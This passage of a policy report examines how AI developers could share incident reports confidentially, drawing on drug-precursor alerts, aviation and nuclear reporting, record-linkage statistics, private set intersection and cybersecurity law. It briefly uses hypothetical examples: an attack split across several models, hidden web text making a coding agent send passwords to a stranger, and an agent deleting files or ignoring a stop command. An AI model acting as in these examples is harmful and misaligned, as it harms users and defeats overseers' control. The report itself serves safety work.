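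PICS also depends on officials who have other duties. Besides the automatic emails, INCB sends special alerts to a named contact in each country. It has to keep asking governments to report changes to these contacts, because an alert sent to someone who has left the agency won't stop a shipment. In the year to November 2024, INCB trained over 120 officials from 40 countries to use PICS.

### How companies take part

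Chemical companies are not members of PICS, so they report suspicious orders to an authority in their own country. A manufacturer might report a new customer who wants an unusual quantity, pays in an odd way or can't explain what the chemical is for. If the authority considers the report important enough, it can enter the incident in PICS, where authorities in other countries can compare it with their own cases.

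INCB wants more of this cooperation and has repeatedly called voluntary work with industry crucial. Its glossary describes a suspicious order as one that is questionable, dishonest or unusual and gives reason to believe that the chemical is going to illegal drug makers. Companies are often the first able to notice such an order. But many firms that handle useful chemicals don't think of themselves as part of the drug problem, and their governments may not know that the firms exist. INCB has therefore helped several countries map the industries that make, use or trade in these chemicals, so that officials know whom to warn.

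Some companies have a more direct channel through GRIDS, an INCB programme on dangerous substances outside the treaties. According to the UN Information Service, more than 100 global companies in 19 sectors regularly use it to share information with governments about new synthetic drugs and chemicals, but it isn't a forum where competing suppliers compare customer lists.

INCB also looks for evidence beyond what companies report. In 2024 it began developing software to search the open internet for suspicious advertisements of precursors and equipment. The software can find advertisements but not private orders. It doesn't need the seller's cooperation, just as press-based databases of AI incidents don't need the developer's.

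### What an AI version would have to change

PICS is most relevant to AI developers when an outsider deliberately misuses their models. Suppose someone splits the planning of a cyberattack across three companies' models and asks each for a part that looks harmless. Each company may see one odd conversation and close the account. If the companies could compare payment details, wording or the timing of requests, they might discover they had the same customer. But de-identification would normally remove those details.

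Reports about a model's own failures differ from reports about suspected attackers. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files without permission, other developers need to know what caused it, but not who the customer is. The developer is also reporting on itself, as a pilot does, rather than on someone else, as a customs officer does. A single AI scheme that handled both kinds of report would have to keep identifying details about suspected attackers long enough to compare them, while removing details that exposed the reporting company.

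Developers could copy the structure of PICS more closely by reporting to public authorities, which would then exchange reports internationally. Those authorities could investigate in ways that companies can't, and developers would not have to reveal their customers to competitors. But this would add a step at which a warning might not be passed on. United's warning was not passed on in 1974, and news of some stopped shipments still doesn't reach INCB.

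## Can reports be matched without exposing who sent them?

The details that link two reports often reveal who sent them. Suppose two AI developers each report that an intruder got into the computers where they test their agents. The same contractor had set up both companies' computers, and both break-ins happened in the same week and involved the same configuration error. An analyst who saw all this would suspect a single intruder. But a competitor who knew which developers used that contractor might work out who had sent the reports. The receiving body could prevent this by deleting the contractor's name, but it would lose some of the evidence linking the two cases.

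### Putting a number on a resemblance

The officers who connected six seizures by their jerry cans and labels judged the similarities by eye. In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a way to calculate how much weight such similarities should carry. Their method is still widely used to link records about the same person, according to *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016).

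The method compares two records field by field and needs two probabilities for each field: *m*, the chance that the field agrees if the records belong together, and *u*, the chance that it agrees if they are unrelated. Each agreement multiplies the odds of a match by *m*/*u*. If both reports mention cloud servers, the odds barely change, because most unrelated reports would mention them too.

The table applies this to the two break-ins, with invented figures. A match here means the same intruder was responsible for both. Before comparing details, the analyst assumes that one pair of reports matches for every 1,000 that don't.

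| Detail on which the reports agree | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Odds of a match so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.001 |
| Same contractor | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.009 |
| Same week | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.144 |
| Same configuration error | 0.9 | 0.03 | 30 | 4.32 |

Odds of 4.32 to 1 correspond to a probability of 4.32/5.32, or about 81%, that the reports match. Deleting the contractor's name would lower the odds to 0.48 to 1, or about 32%, making a coincidence more likely than a match.

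Each disagreement multiplies the odds of a match by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*), which lowers them. If the break-ins had happened in different weeks, the final odds would have been about 0.057, a probability of 5%.

Fellegi and Sunter then sort the pairs with two cut-offs. Pairs above the upper one count as matches, pairs below the lower one don't, and people examine the rest. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) explains that this rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided for the error rates the user will accept. Choosing the cut-offs is subjective, though, and should depend on how the matches will be used. A match probability of 81% may justify telephoning both companies, but it wouldn't justify closing a customer's account, since nearly one in five such pairs would be unrelated.

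### When two clues are really one

The multiplication assumes that the fields are independent once we know whether the reports match. For example, two unrelated reports that name the same contractor must be no more likely than other unrelated reports to name the same configuration error.

That could easily be false here. Suppose the contractor sets up every customer's computers from one template that contains the error. Any two of its customers will then probably report the same error, regardless of who broke in. If two unrelated reports share the contractor, the chance that they also share the error might be 0.6 instead of 0.03. The original calculation in effect counted the contractor twice. Correcting this lowers the multiplier for the error from 30 to 1.5 and the odds of a match from 4.32 to 0.216, a probability of about 18%.

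The analyst would still have found something useful, because the contractor needs to fix its template. But it would be a mistake to warn the industry that a single intruder was targeting its companies.

Statisticians can test the independence assumption or model the dependence between fields, according to *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024). Both require a lot of data, as does estimating *m* and *u*. A scheme that received 50 reports a year would have 1,225 pairs to compare. At odds of 1 to 1,000, only about one of those pairs would be a true match, which is far too few to estimate *m*. Analysts would have to estimate most of the figures using their own judgement. This might still be worth doing, because they would have to consider how often unrelated reports would look alike.

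### Hiding one company among six

NASA can leave the airport in a report after removing the pilot's name, because many other pilots land there. Privacy researchers measure this kind of protection with *k*-anonymity. A set of records is *k*-anonymous if every record shares its potentially identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others. For a single report from a company, we can think of *k* as the number of companies that could have sent it.

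If a scheme has six members, *k*, the number of members that could have sent a given report, can't exceed six even when the report is blank. Suppose all six sell a coding agent, three of them use the same contractor, and one of those three released a new model last month. A report about a coding agent could have come from any of the six. If it also mentions the contractor, three candidates remain, and if it mentions the new model too, only one remains.

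Leaving out the new model would keep *k* at three, but this protects the sender less than it seems to, because each of the contractor's other two customers knows that it didn't send the report and has only two candidates to consider. If one of those two had an unexplained outage that week, the sender is easy to guess.

Even a published count of reports can reveal who sent one. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) consider a confidential system for harassment complaints at Yale. A professor at the law school who has harassed a student learns very little if the total for the whole university rises by one, but if the law school's total rises by one shortly after the harassment, he may guess that she has reported him. They recommend publishing totals on fixed dates, such as twice a semester, so that the timing reveals less.

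With so few companies, a scheme can't rely on removing details. The alternative is to keep them and restrict who can see them.

### A trusted analyst who sees everything

In the simplest arrangement, members send full, named reports to an outside analyst or a small team. The analyst compares the reports and calls companies whose accounts look alike. If the incidents are connected, the analyst writes a warning that omits details the companies need to keep private, and the other members see only the warning.

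Canadian universities use a version of this to detect cyberattacks. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes a programme in which 106 research and educational institutions send their network logs, unencrypted, to their internet provider, CANARIE. CANARIE looks for outside internet addresses that contact at least a certain number of institutions within a set time. In earlier research, this rule found 95% of attacks on more than one institution.

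However, institutions hesitate to hand over complete logs. Most of the internet addresses in them have nothing to do with an attack, so CANARIE learns far more than it needs. Privacy laws in several places also treat these addresses as personal information.

A central analyst for AI developers would concentrate the same risk, because one theft, or one employee who left for a competitor, could expose every member's failures at once. But an analyst can do things that are very hard to automate. For example, one company may report that its agent ignored a stop command, while another reports that a process kept running after an engineer cancelled it. The analyst can ask both companies for details to find out whether these are the same flaw.

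### An escrow that waits for a second report

Some companies won't want to show a report even to an analyst unless they know that others have had the same problem. An information escrow lets them submit a report that the analyst sees only if others report the same problem.

Ayres and Unkovic proposed an information escrow for victims of harassment, who may be afraid to be the only accuser. A victim deposits a complaint with an intermediary, which forwards it to the authorities only after receiving an agreed number of complaints about the same person. Accusers don't know whether anyone else has already complained. Unless they have colluded, they can't be copying each other's complaints, so any similarities are better evidence that the complaints are true.

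Many reports in an escrow may never be matched. Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where a professor might harass up to four students. When two complaints triggered release, the chance that the university would investigate a harasser rose from 27.3% to 31.2%, but nearly 75% of the deposits stayed in escrow. When release required three complaints, 97.1% stayed in escrow and the chance of an investigation fell by 2.7%. Ayres and Unkovic call the model crude, and they based its inputs on informal estimates from professors and students. The results illustrate how an escrow could help or backfire, but they can't be used to estimate how often a real one would do either.

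For safety lessons, waiting for a second report could be disastrous. If United had put its crew's October 1974 report into an escrow that released reports only when two matched, the report would still have been there when Flight 514 hit the mountain, unless another crew had reported the same mistake. An escrow makes more sense for suspicions about a customer or supplier, because a second report makes the first much more credible. A company that has found a hazard should warn the others before they encounter it too.

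The non-profit Callisto designed an escrow in which even the intermediary can't read an unmatched report. Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Callisto*, describe the system, which is for victims of sexual assault and harassment. In outline, it works like this:

1. The user writes an account and identifies the perpetrator by an exact identifier, such as an email address, a phone number or the address of a social media page.
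2. The user's computer disguises the identifier and sends it to a key server. With the server's secret key, the two machines turn it into a random-looking value, which only the user's computer sees. The same identifier always produces the same value.
3. From this value, the computer calculates a matching tag and a straight line, *y* = *ax* + *k*. It then encrypts the account so that anyone else needs *k* to open it.
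4. The computer sends the database the tag, the encrypted account and one point on the line, also encrypted. Each user has a different *x*, so two users who name the same person send different points on the same line.
5. When the database finds two identical tags, Callisto assigns each user an outside lawyer. The lawyer can decrypt the points, calculate *k* and read the accounts.

One point doesn't reveal *k*, because many lines pass through it, but two points determine the line. Suppose the line is *y* = 3*x* + 7, and the users' points are (2, 13) and (5, 22). The slope is 9/3 = 3, and extending the line back to *x* = 0 gives *k* = 7. Callisto uses far larger numbers. If one user reports the same person twice, both reports produce the same point, so nobody can open either.

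Callisto chose lawyers partly because attorney–client privilege protects what they learn from a victim. It also wanted a person to consider whether a claim might be false before anything else happened.

The system still depends on keeping the key server secure, because a thief who stole its key could try likely names one by one and unmask the records. Callisto therefore splits the key between two servers with different administrators. Someone might also file a false report in the hope of opening a genuine one. To guard against this, Callisto admits users only by invitation and relies on the lawyers' judgement. *Cryptography for #MeToo* proposes a later system, WhoToo, which would make false accusations traceable and keep the accused's identity confidential. Something similar might be useful in an AI scheme, because a developer could otherwise invent a report to find out what its competitors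 had deposited.

### Comparing lists without showing them

Sometimes companies don't need to exchange accounts of incidents. Two developers might only want to know whether they have banned the same customer, without showing each other their lists of email addresses.

The companies could hash the addresses and compare the results, but this may not keep the addresses secret. A hash function turns a piece of data into a random-looking string of characters, and the same data always gives the same string. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has warned businesses that hashing doesn't make data anonymous. If there are few enough possible values, anyone can hash them all and look for the string in question.

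A computer can quickly undo the hashing of a phone number by trying every possible number. *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers* estimated that there are about 118 billion possible mobile phone numbers and that a consumer graphics card could try them all in under 150 seconds. The FTC alleged that the counselling service BetterHelp sent Facebook the hashed email addresses of people seeking therapy, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing.

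Hashing protects a value that nobody could guess, such as a long and unusual jailbreak prompt. But if an attacker changes one letter of the prompt, an ordinary hash no longer matches. Perceptual hashes, which people use to compare images, tolerate small changes. However, *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) found that an attacker can work backwards from all the commonly used kinds, and concluded that these hashes are almost as sensitive as the original images.

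Private set intersection (PSI) avoids the guessing problem by adding secret keys. *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (2022) describes a common version for two parties, here companies A and B:

1. Both companies use the same hash function to turn each item on their lists into a number.
2. Each company scrambles its numbers with its own secret key and sends them to the other.
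3. B scrambles A's numbers again with B's key and sends them back.
4. A scrambles B's numbers with A's key and looks for numbers that appear on both lists.

This works because the order of the two keys makes no difference. As a toy example, suppose scrambling means raising a number to the power of the key and keeping the remainder after dividing by 23. Both companies have an item whose number is 6. A's key is 3 and B's key is 5. If A goes first, 6 becomes 9 and then 8. If B goes first, 6 becomes 2 and then 8. The results match, so A knows that B has the item too. In a real system the numbers are so large that nobody can feasibly work out the keys, and A can't test guesses against B's scrambled list without B's key.

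A company can still cheat by adding guesses to its own list and seeing which ones match. Hagen and colleagues note that private set intersection can't prevent this probing. They demonstrated it on ordinary messaging services, querying Signal about every mobile number in the United States. Limiting how many items each company may submit would slow the probing. Members could also agree to submit only items for which they have evidence.

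PSI also doesn't hide who submitted a matching item when there are only two parties. If company A finds a banned customer on the list of matches, it knows that company B has banned that customer too. A scheme with more members can give each company less information.

Arpaci and colleagues developed a way to find items that appear on at least a chosen number of institutions' lists. It works like Callisto's line, but uses a curve when the threshold is above two. Each institution learns which of its own items reached the threshold, but not which other institutions have them. The central collector learns which institutions share an item without learning what it is. In a test on real network logs from 33 institutions, with up to 144,045 internet addresses each, the calculation took 170 seconds, whereas the best earlier method would have taken several days.

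Cryptography reduces how much trust the members need, but doesn't eliminate the need for it. The proof of security assumes that all the parties follow the protocol, even if they try to learn what they can from it. In the simpler of the two versions, the members must also trust the collector not to collude with any of them.

### Lantern

Technology companies already compare identifiers through Lantern, a programme against online child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched it in August 2023 after a two-year pilot.

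When a company finds abuse on its platform, it reviews the case manually and may upload a "signal" to Lantern, such as a web address, the hash of a file, a keyword or information about an account. The company tags the signal with the type of harm. Other members can search the database, but Lantern doesn't ban anyone automatically, and members have to investigate for themselves before they act.

Lantern is closest to the trusted analyst, except that its members do the analysis. It relies on vetting, legal agreements and restricted access to a database on Meta's ThreatExchange platform. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, it had 31 members at the end of that year, including three financial institutions. Members shared 983,602 signals in 2025, bringing the total since launch to more than two million. About 96% of the year's signals were web addresses and hashes,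 and less than 1% were account information.

Members reported that these signals led them to act against about 31,500 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content in 2025, in addition to what the original companies had done. The account figure was less than a third of the 102,082 in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The drop is hard to interpret because companies don't have to report outcomes and are still changing how they count them. They also shared less account information than the year before, and some signals were stale by the time others looked at them. The number of signals is therefore a poor guide to how much Lantern achieves.

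Individual cases give better evidence that the links are useful. Meta investigated a man who appeared to be selling abuse material and shared signals and background information about him. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, then identified a network of 18 accounts connected with suspected sales or purchases. The Tech Coalition says these payments would otherwise have been hard to recognise as related to abuse. It now encourages companies to share several signals about each offender, because one may match when another doesn't.

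An innocent person could lose an account because of a false match, so somebody has to check each match. The consultancy BSR, which assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, says companies need dedicated resources to use Lantern well. BSR also expects Lantern to help smaller companies decide which cases are most urgent.

Lantern shows that competitors will exchange identifiers on a large scale when the reports are about offenders. Like PICS, it is much weaker evidence that members would report their own mistakes.

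### Free text and exact identifiers

For written accounts of what went wrong, a trusted analyst is the best of these options. PSI needs exact matches, and two engineers won't describe the same failure in the same words. Related techniques can catch similar entries, such as a name with a typing error, but they are much worse at comparing accounts than a person who understands both. An escrow would also need a person to decide whether two accounts were similar enough, and Ayres and Unkovic expect many close calls. With 50 reports a year, one analyst could read them all.

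Private set intersection (PSI) suits exact identifiers, such as email addresses, payment details or the hash of a malicious file, particularly if most entries concern people who may have done nothing wrong. An escrow like Callisto's is better if the companies also want a match to release the accounts behind the identifiers. If the companies have already confirmed the abuse and can lawfully share the details, a restricted database like Lantern's may be enough.

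Even with these protections, a small group offers little anonymity. If one of six developers learns that another member has the same item on its list, it has only five companies to consider.

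## Why would a company report, and what protects it when it does?

In a group of six developers, a company that sends in a report has to assume that the others may work out who sent it. Before reporting, it will want to know what could happen if they do.

Suppose a developer's coding agent deletes a customer's files, and the developer's engineers write up the cause for the receiving body. The customer's lawyers could demand the write-up and use it to argue that the developer knew about the weakness. A regulator might open an investigation. Other customers might hear about the failure and leave, while competitors might learn how to avoid it without investigating it themselves.

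The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value when companies have these fears. It also expects companies to share less if taking part in a voluntary scheme can legally oblige them to report to a regulator.

The receiving body can harm a company by leaking its reports. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes a complaint about CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reports of security flaws. In January 2003 the security firm Next Generation Software Services claimed that CERT had passed its reports to third parties, including potential competitors. The firm eventually cut ties with CERT. In another case, a hacker intercepted documents from CERT and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

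A company that reports an incident may get help fixing the problem, and Gal-Or and Ghose suggest that reporting can also persuade customers that the company takes security seriously. But most of the value goes to others, because the company already knows what is in its report.

### What economists' models predict

Economists have studied this problem in cybersecurity, where the US government has encouraged companies to share information since the late 1990s. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. When they share what they learn, one firm's spending partly protects the other, so each can reach the same level of security for less money, and each spends less. Both firms are better off, though overall security may rise or fall depending on how well one firm's spending substitutes for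 the other's.

But each firm does even better if it receives information without sending any. Gordon and colleagues conclude that, without some added incentive, firms will break the agreement and invest too little in security.

This free-riding can affect how hard developers look for flaws, as well as whether they report them. A developer that expects to hear about new jailbreaks from its competitors may hire fewer testers. It would then have less to report, even if it reported everything it found.

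Gordon and colleagues left out another reason to stay silent. They assumed in their model that a firm gains nothing when the other firm suffers a breach. They acknowledge that a gain, such as winning the other firm's customers, would alone give it some incentive not to help.

Gal-Or and Ghose are more optimistic. In their model, which also has two firms, better security makes customers buy more, and sharing reduces price competition. When one firm shares more, the other responds by sharing and investing more too. The benefits are greatest when the two products are close substitutes, which would make AI developers good candidates. Even so, companies left to themselves share less than is best for society.

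Their optimistic conclusions depend on customers noticing the improvement. Customers can't see what happens inside a confidential scheme, though they may be able to see which companies belong to it. Both papers use mathematical models, which can identify incentives but can't measure their strength in a real industry.

### Six companies and a report that costs 3

An invented example illustrates the free-rider problem. Six companies each have one failure to report in every round. Reporting it leaves the sender 3 units worse off and each of the other five companies 1 unit better off.

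If everyone reports, each company gives up 3 and receives 5, for a net gain of 2. If one company withholds its report while the others send theirs, it receives 5 and gives up nothing. Whatever the others do, withholding leaves a company 3 better off in that round. But if all six reason this way, nobody reports and everyone gets 0.

Now suppose the companies meet round after round, and the others permanently exclude anyone who withholds. A withholder gets 5 once and nothing afterwards, while a company that reports gets 2 every time. To compare these, we need the discount factor, *δ*, which is how much a company values a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now. Reporting forever is worth

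2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2/(1 − *δ*).

This is at least 5 when *δ* is at least 0.6. A company will have a lower *δ* if it badly needs money this quarter or doubts the scheme will still exist next year.

It is unrealistic to assume that the others always notice a missing report. Suppose they detect withholding only a quarter of the time. A habitual withholder then gets 5 now and has a three-quarters chance of being in the same position next round. If *V* is the total value of withholding,

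*V* = 5 + 0.75*δV*, so *V* = 5/(1 − 0.75*δ*).

Reporting is now worthwhile only if *δ* is at least 6/7, or about 0.86.

More generally, if a report costs *c* and the others detect withholding with probability *p*, the threshold is *c*/(*c* + *p*(5 − *c*)). The table gives the threshold for several costs.

| Cost of a report to its sender | Threshold for *δ* if withholding is always detected | Threshold for *δ* if it is detected a quarter of the time |
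|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A scheme can therefore encourage reporting by making it less risky or by getting better at noticing which members don't report. Legal protection and confidentiality both reduce the risk, but confidentiality also makes it harder for members to notice who isn't contributing, so the receiving body would have to watch for that.

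Exclusion is also a clumsy penalty in a small group. If the six exclude one member, each of the remaining five gains only 4 − 3 = 1 per round. After a second exclusion the gain is zero, and nobody has a reason to continue. Members who foresee this may overlook a missing report. An excluded company would also stop receiving warnings, which puts its customers at greater risk.

Real failures don't happen at regular intervals, so a company that reports nothing may have had none or may be hiding some. Other companies could therefore punish one that had nothing to report.

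### Keeping hospital reports out of court

The FAA's ban on using ASRS reports for enforcement makes reporting less risky for pilots, whose main worry is the FAA. Hospitals worry more about being sued. In 2005 Congress tried to reassure them with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act.

Under the Act, a hospital can send accounts of errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, an outside body listed by the US health department that analyses them. Material that the hospital prepares for this purpose is privileged. With narrow exceptions, a patient who sues can't demand it or use it as evidence, and nobody can get it through a public-records request. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it can be fined. The Act also forbids a hospital from punishing an employee for reporting in good faith.

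The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. A patient can still obtain her medical record, and a hospital can't hide an existing record by sending a copy to a patient safety organisation.

Courts have had more trouble with documents that serve two purposes. Many states require hospitals to keep or file incident reports, and some hospitals put these into the same protected system as their voluntary reports. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that information the state required in an incident report was not privileged. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the same court softened this rule by letting hospitals keep information in the protected system as long as they also met the state's reporting requirements.

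Florida's Supreme Court went further in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017). Voters had amended the state constitution to give patients access to records of adverse medical incidents. The court ruled that the federal Act did not override this right and that reports required by state law were not privileged. In 2024 a federal appeals court read the privilege more broadly in *In re BayCare Medical Group*, holding that a document could remain privileged even if the hospital also used it for something else.

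An AI developer could face the same difficulty if it had to report a serious incident to a regulator under one law and wanted to send an account of it to a confidential scheme under another. If it used one document for both, a court might decide that the voluntary report had lost its protection. Writing two documents would be safer, but it would take more work, and lawyers could compare them if either became public.

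### Protection for sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is closer to what AI developers would need, because it protects companies that share information with each other as well as with the government. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a malicious website or a method of defeating a security control, and "defensive measures" against such threats.

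A company that follows the Act's rules is protected from lawsuits over the sharing itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss any case against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator. Under the same section, the Act doesn't require anyone to share an indicator, or to warn others or act after receiving one. Without that provision, a company's lawyers might advise it not to look at the warnings at all.

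Under the U.S. Code, competitors don't violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators for cybersecurity purposes. This exemption doesn't cover some kinds of information, including prices and customer lists. Developers that wanted to compare lists of banned customers would need legal advice about whether those count as customer lists.

A company that shares information with the federal government also keeps any trade secret protection or legal privilege it had, and agencies must withhold the material from public-records requests. Regulators can't use it to take enforcement action over a company's lawful activities, but they can use it to inform rules about preventing cyberattacks. The government may also use it to investigate certain crimes, including espionage and identity theft.

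The Act's protections have gaps. They cover a company only for sharing information about a break-in, so a customer who loses data can still sue over the break-in itself. The provision on keeping legal privilege mentions only sharing with the federal government, so a developer that sent its lawyers' analysis of an incident to a private receiving body would need another way to keep that analysis privileged.

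It is also unclear how many of the incidents AI developers might report would count as cyber threats. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. A jailbreak might qualify as a way of defeating a security control, but an incident in which an agent mistakenly deletes its user's files, with no attacker involved, is much less likely to qualify.

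Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI, but he would like Congress to add things like distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

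Companies also can't be sure how long the Act will last. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. It lapsed again briefly before President Trump signed another extension on 3 February. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that this extension applies retroactively from the original expiry.

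The Act's latest extension runs until 11 December 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House has passed a defence bill that would renew the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, published on 17 November 2026, calls the bill's future uncertain.

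The obstacle is that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal to include an amendment that has little to do with cybersecurity. The amendment would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

The uncertainty already affects AI. The US Treasury has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to help companies and agencies find and patch software vulnerabilities quickly. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes a letter in which industry associations warned that the programme would be at risk if the Act expired.

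A statute written for AI incidents could avoid some of these problems. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, David Robusto of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a voluntary national reporting hub with confidentiality guaranteed by law. He would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology run it, partly because that agency doesn't regulate anyone. Reporters could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and employees would be protected from retaliation. The memo doesn't propose protection from lawsuits over the incidents themselves, which may be what a company fears most.

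### When protection changed

Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment and exposure in the press. Parliament then passed a law that gave them immunity from prosecution and discipline if they reported an incident within 72 hours. The immunity did not cover accidents, sabotage, or negligence due to alcohol or drugs. The law also required that reporters' identities be kept confidential and set penalties for anyone who revealed them.

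According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, an international safety group, the Danish air traffic control provider received 15 reports in the year before the new system began and 980 in its first year. Air traffic can't have grown nearly that much, so controllers must have been reporting events they would previously have kept to themselves.

But Parliament made reporting compulsory at the same time, with a penalty for controllers who failed to report, so we can't tell from the Danish figures how much of the increase came from the protection and how much from the new duty. I would guess that the duty alone would have achieved much less, given how many governments fail to send INCB their compulsory forms, but controllers and governments are very different reporters.

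Protection broke down at three US airlines. By the end of 2008, the pilots' Aviation Safety Action Programs at American Airlines, Delta and Comair had stopped after disputes between unions and managers, largely about discipline. American's had been the first programme of its kind. The pilots' unions no longer trusted the airlines to keep their promises, although the FAA had not withdrawn its own. American and Delta later restarted their programmes.

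Some pilots presumably reported to ASRS instead of to their airlines, and nobody knows how many reports the airlines lost as a result. Still, an employee needs protection from everyone who could punish her.

The lapses in the 2015 Act are a rare chance to see how companies react when they lose protection. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* explains that companies could still share information during a lapse, but the Act didn't protect new exchanges. Michael Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. This is one person's impression, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection retroactively, as it did.

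Sharing can also collapse while the law stays the same. The federal government runs an automated system for exchanging indicators under the Act. Its participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93%, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. Sharing fell mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. The number of indicators had recovered to more than 10 million by 2024, but most of the increase came from a single private participant.

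The evidence that protection encourages reporting is much stronger for individuals than for companies. Legal protection may matter a great deal to a newcomer's lawyers, but companies already in a scheme may care more about whether they trust it and find it useful.

### How nuclear operators keep each other honest

The nuclear industry relies less on legal protection than on pressure among its members. It began doing so after an accident similar to Flight 514's. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but they recovered in time. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there had never received a clear warning about the earlier event. They made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

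Nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. No law requires American operators to join, but all of them have. Much like other receiving bodies, INPO collects reports of events at its members' plants, analyses them and sends out lessons, but it also sends people to inspect the plants.

About every two years, an INPO team visits each plant for a detailed evaluation. The team includes staff on loan from other operators, who know what a well-run control room looks like and take ideas back to their own plants. The evaluators check whether the plant has acted on lessons from elsewhere, and they can find problems it never reported. In the six-company example, visits like these would make it easier to detect when a company fails to report an incident.

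INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating from 1 (the best) to 5. According to Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the chief executives of the member companies meet every year, and INPO tells them how their plants compare. An executive whose plant has a poor rating has to face the other executives, whose businesses that plant endangers.

Operators also have money at stake. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The industry can therefore penalize a badly run plant without excluding it. Such a plant needs warnings and inspections more than others do, and it continues to receive them while paying higher premiums.

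These pressures can take a long time to work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's leaders a damning letter, and the company's chairman and president soon left. INPO's criticism carried much more weight after the NRC closed the plant.

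The law has also protected INPO's reports. INPO gave the NRC copies on condition that the agency keep them confidential, and an activist group sued to obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them, partly because companies might stop volunteering such information if it became public.

American nuclear plants have improved greatly since INPO began. In 1980 the average reactor produced less than 60% of the electricity it would have produced by running at full power all year. Since the early 2000s the figure has been around 90%, and unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer. No American commercial reactor has had another meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island.

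It is hard to know how much of this to credit to INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, operators gained decades of experience, and some of the weaker plants closed or changed hands. Because every operator joined INPO, there are no non-members to compare. INPO also keeps most of its ratings confidential, so outsiders can't check them against later events.

INPO has missed serious problems as well. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the same plant that had the stuck valve in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor. Both INPO's evaluations and the NRC's inspections had missed the corrosion for years.

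INPO's record shows that a few dozen companies can inspect each other and share embarrassing information for more than 40 years. Part of the reason, as Rees's title *Hostages of Each Other* suggests, is that each operator knew one more bad accident at anyone's plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. AI developers may come to feel the same way about a catastrophe caused by a competitor's model.

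The utilities that founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could help another plant without losing customers. AI developers compete for many of the same customers, so they have more to lose by reporting frankly.

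## What is lost when reports stay confidential?

The protections that persuade a company to report also keep its report from people who could use it. Suppose a developer finds that hidden text on a web page can make its coding agent send a customer's passwords to a stranger. If the developer tells only the receiving body, its customers will keep using the agent, and other developers will keep selling agents that may have the same flaw.

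### Four audiences

The customers who use the agent are in danger now. They need to hear within hours that they should stop letting it browse the web and should change their passwords, but they don't need to know how the hidden text works. Warning them may be expensive for the developer, because customers know whose agent they are using and some may leave or sue.

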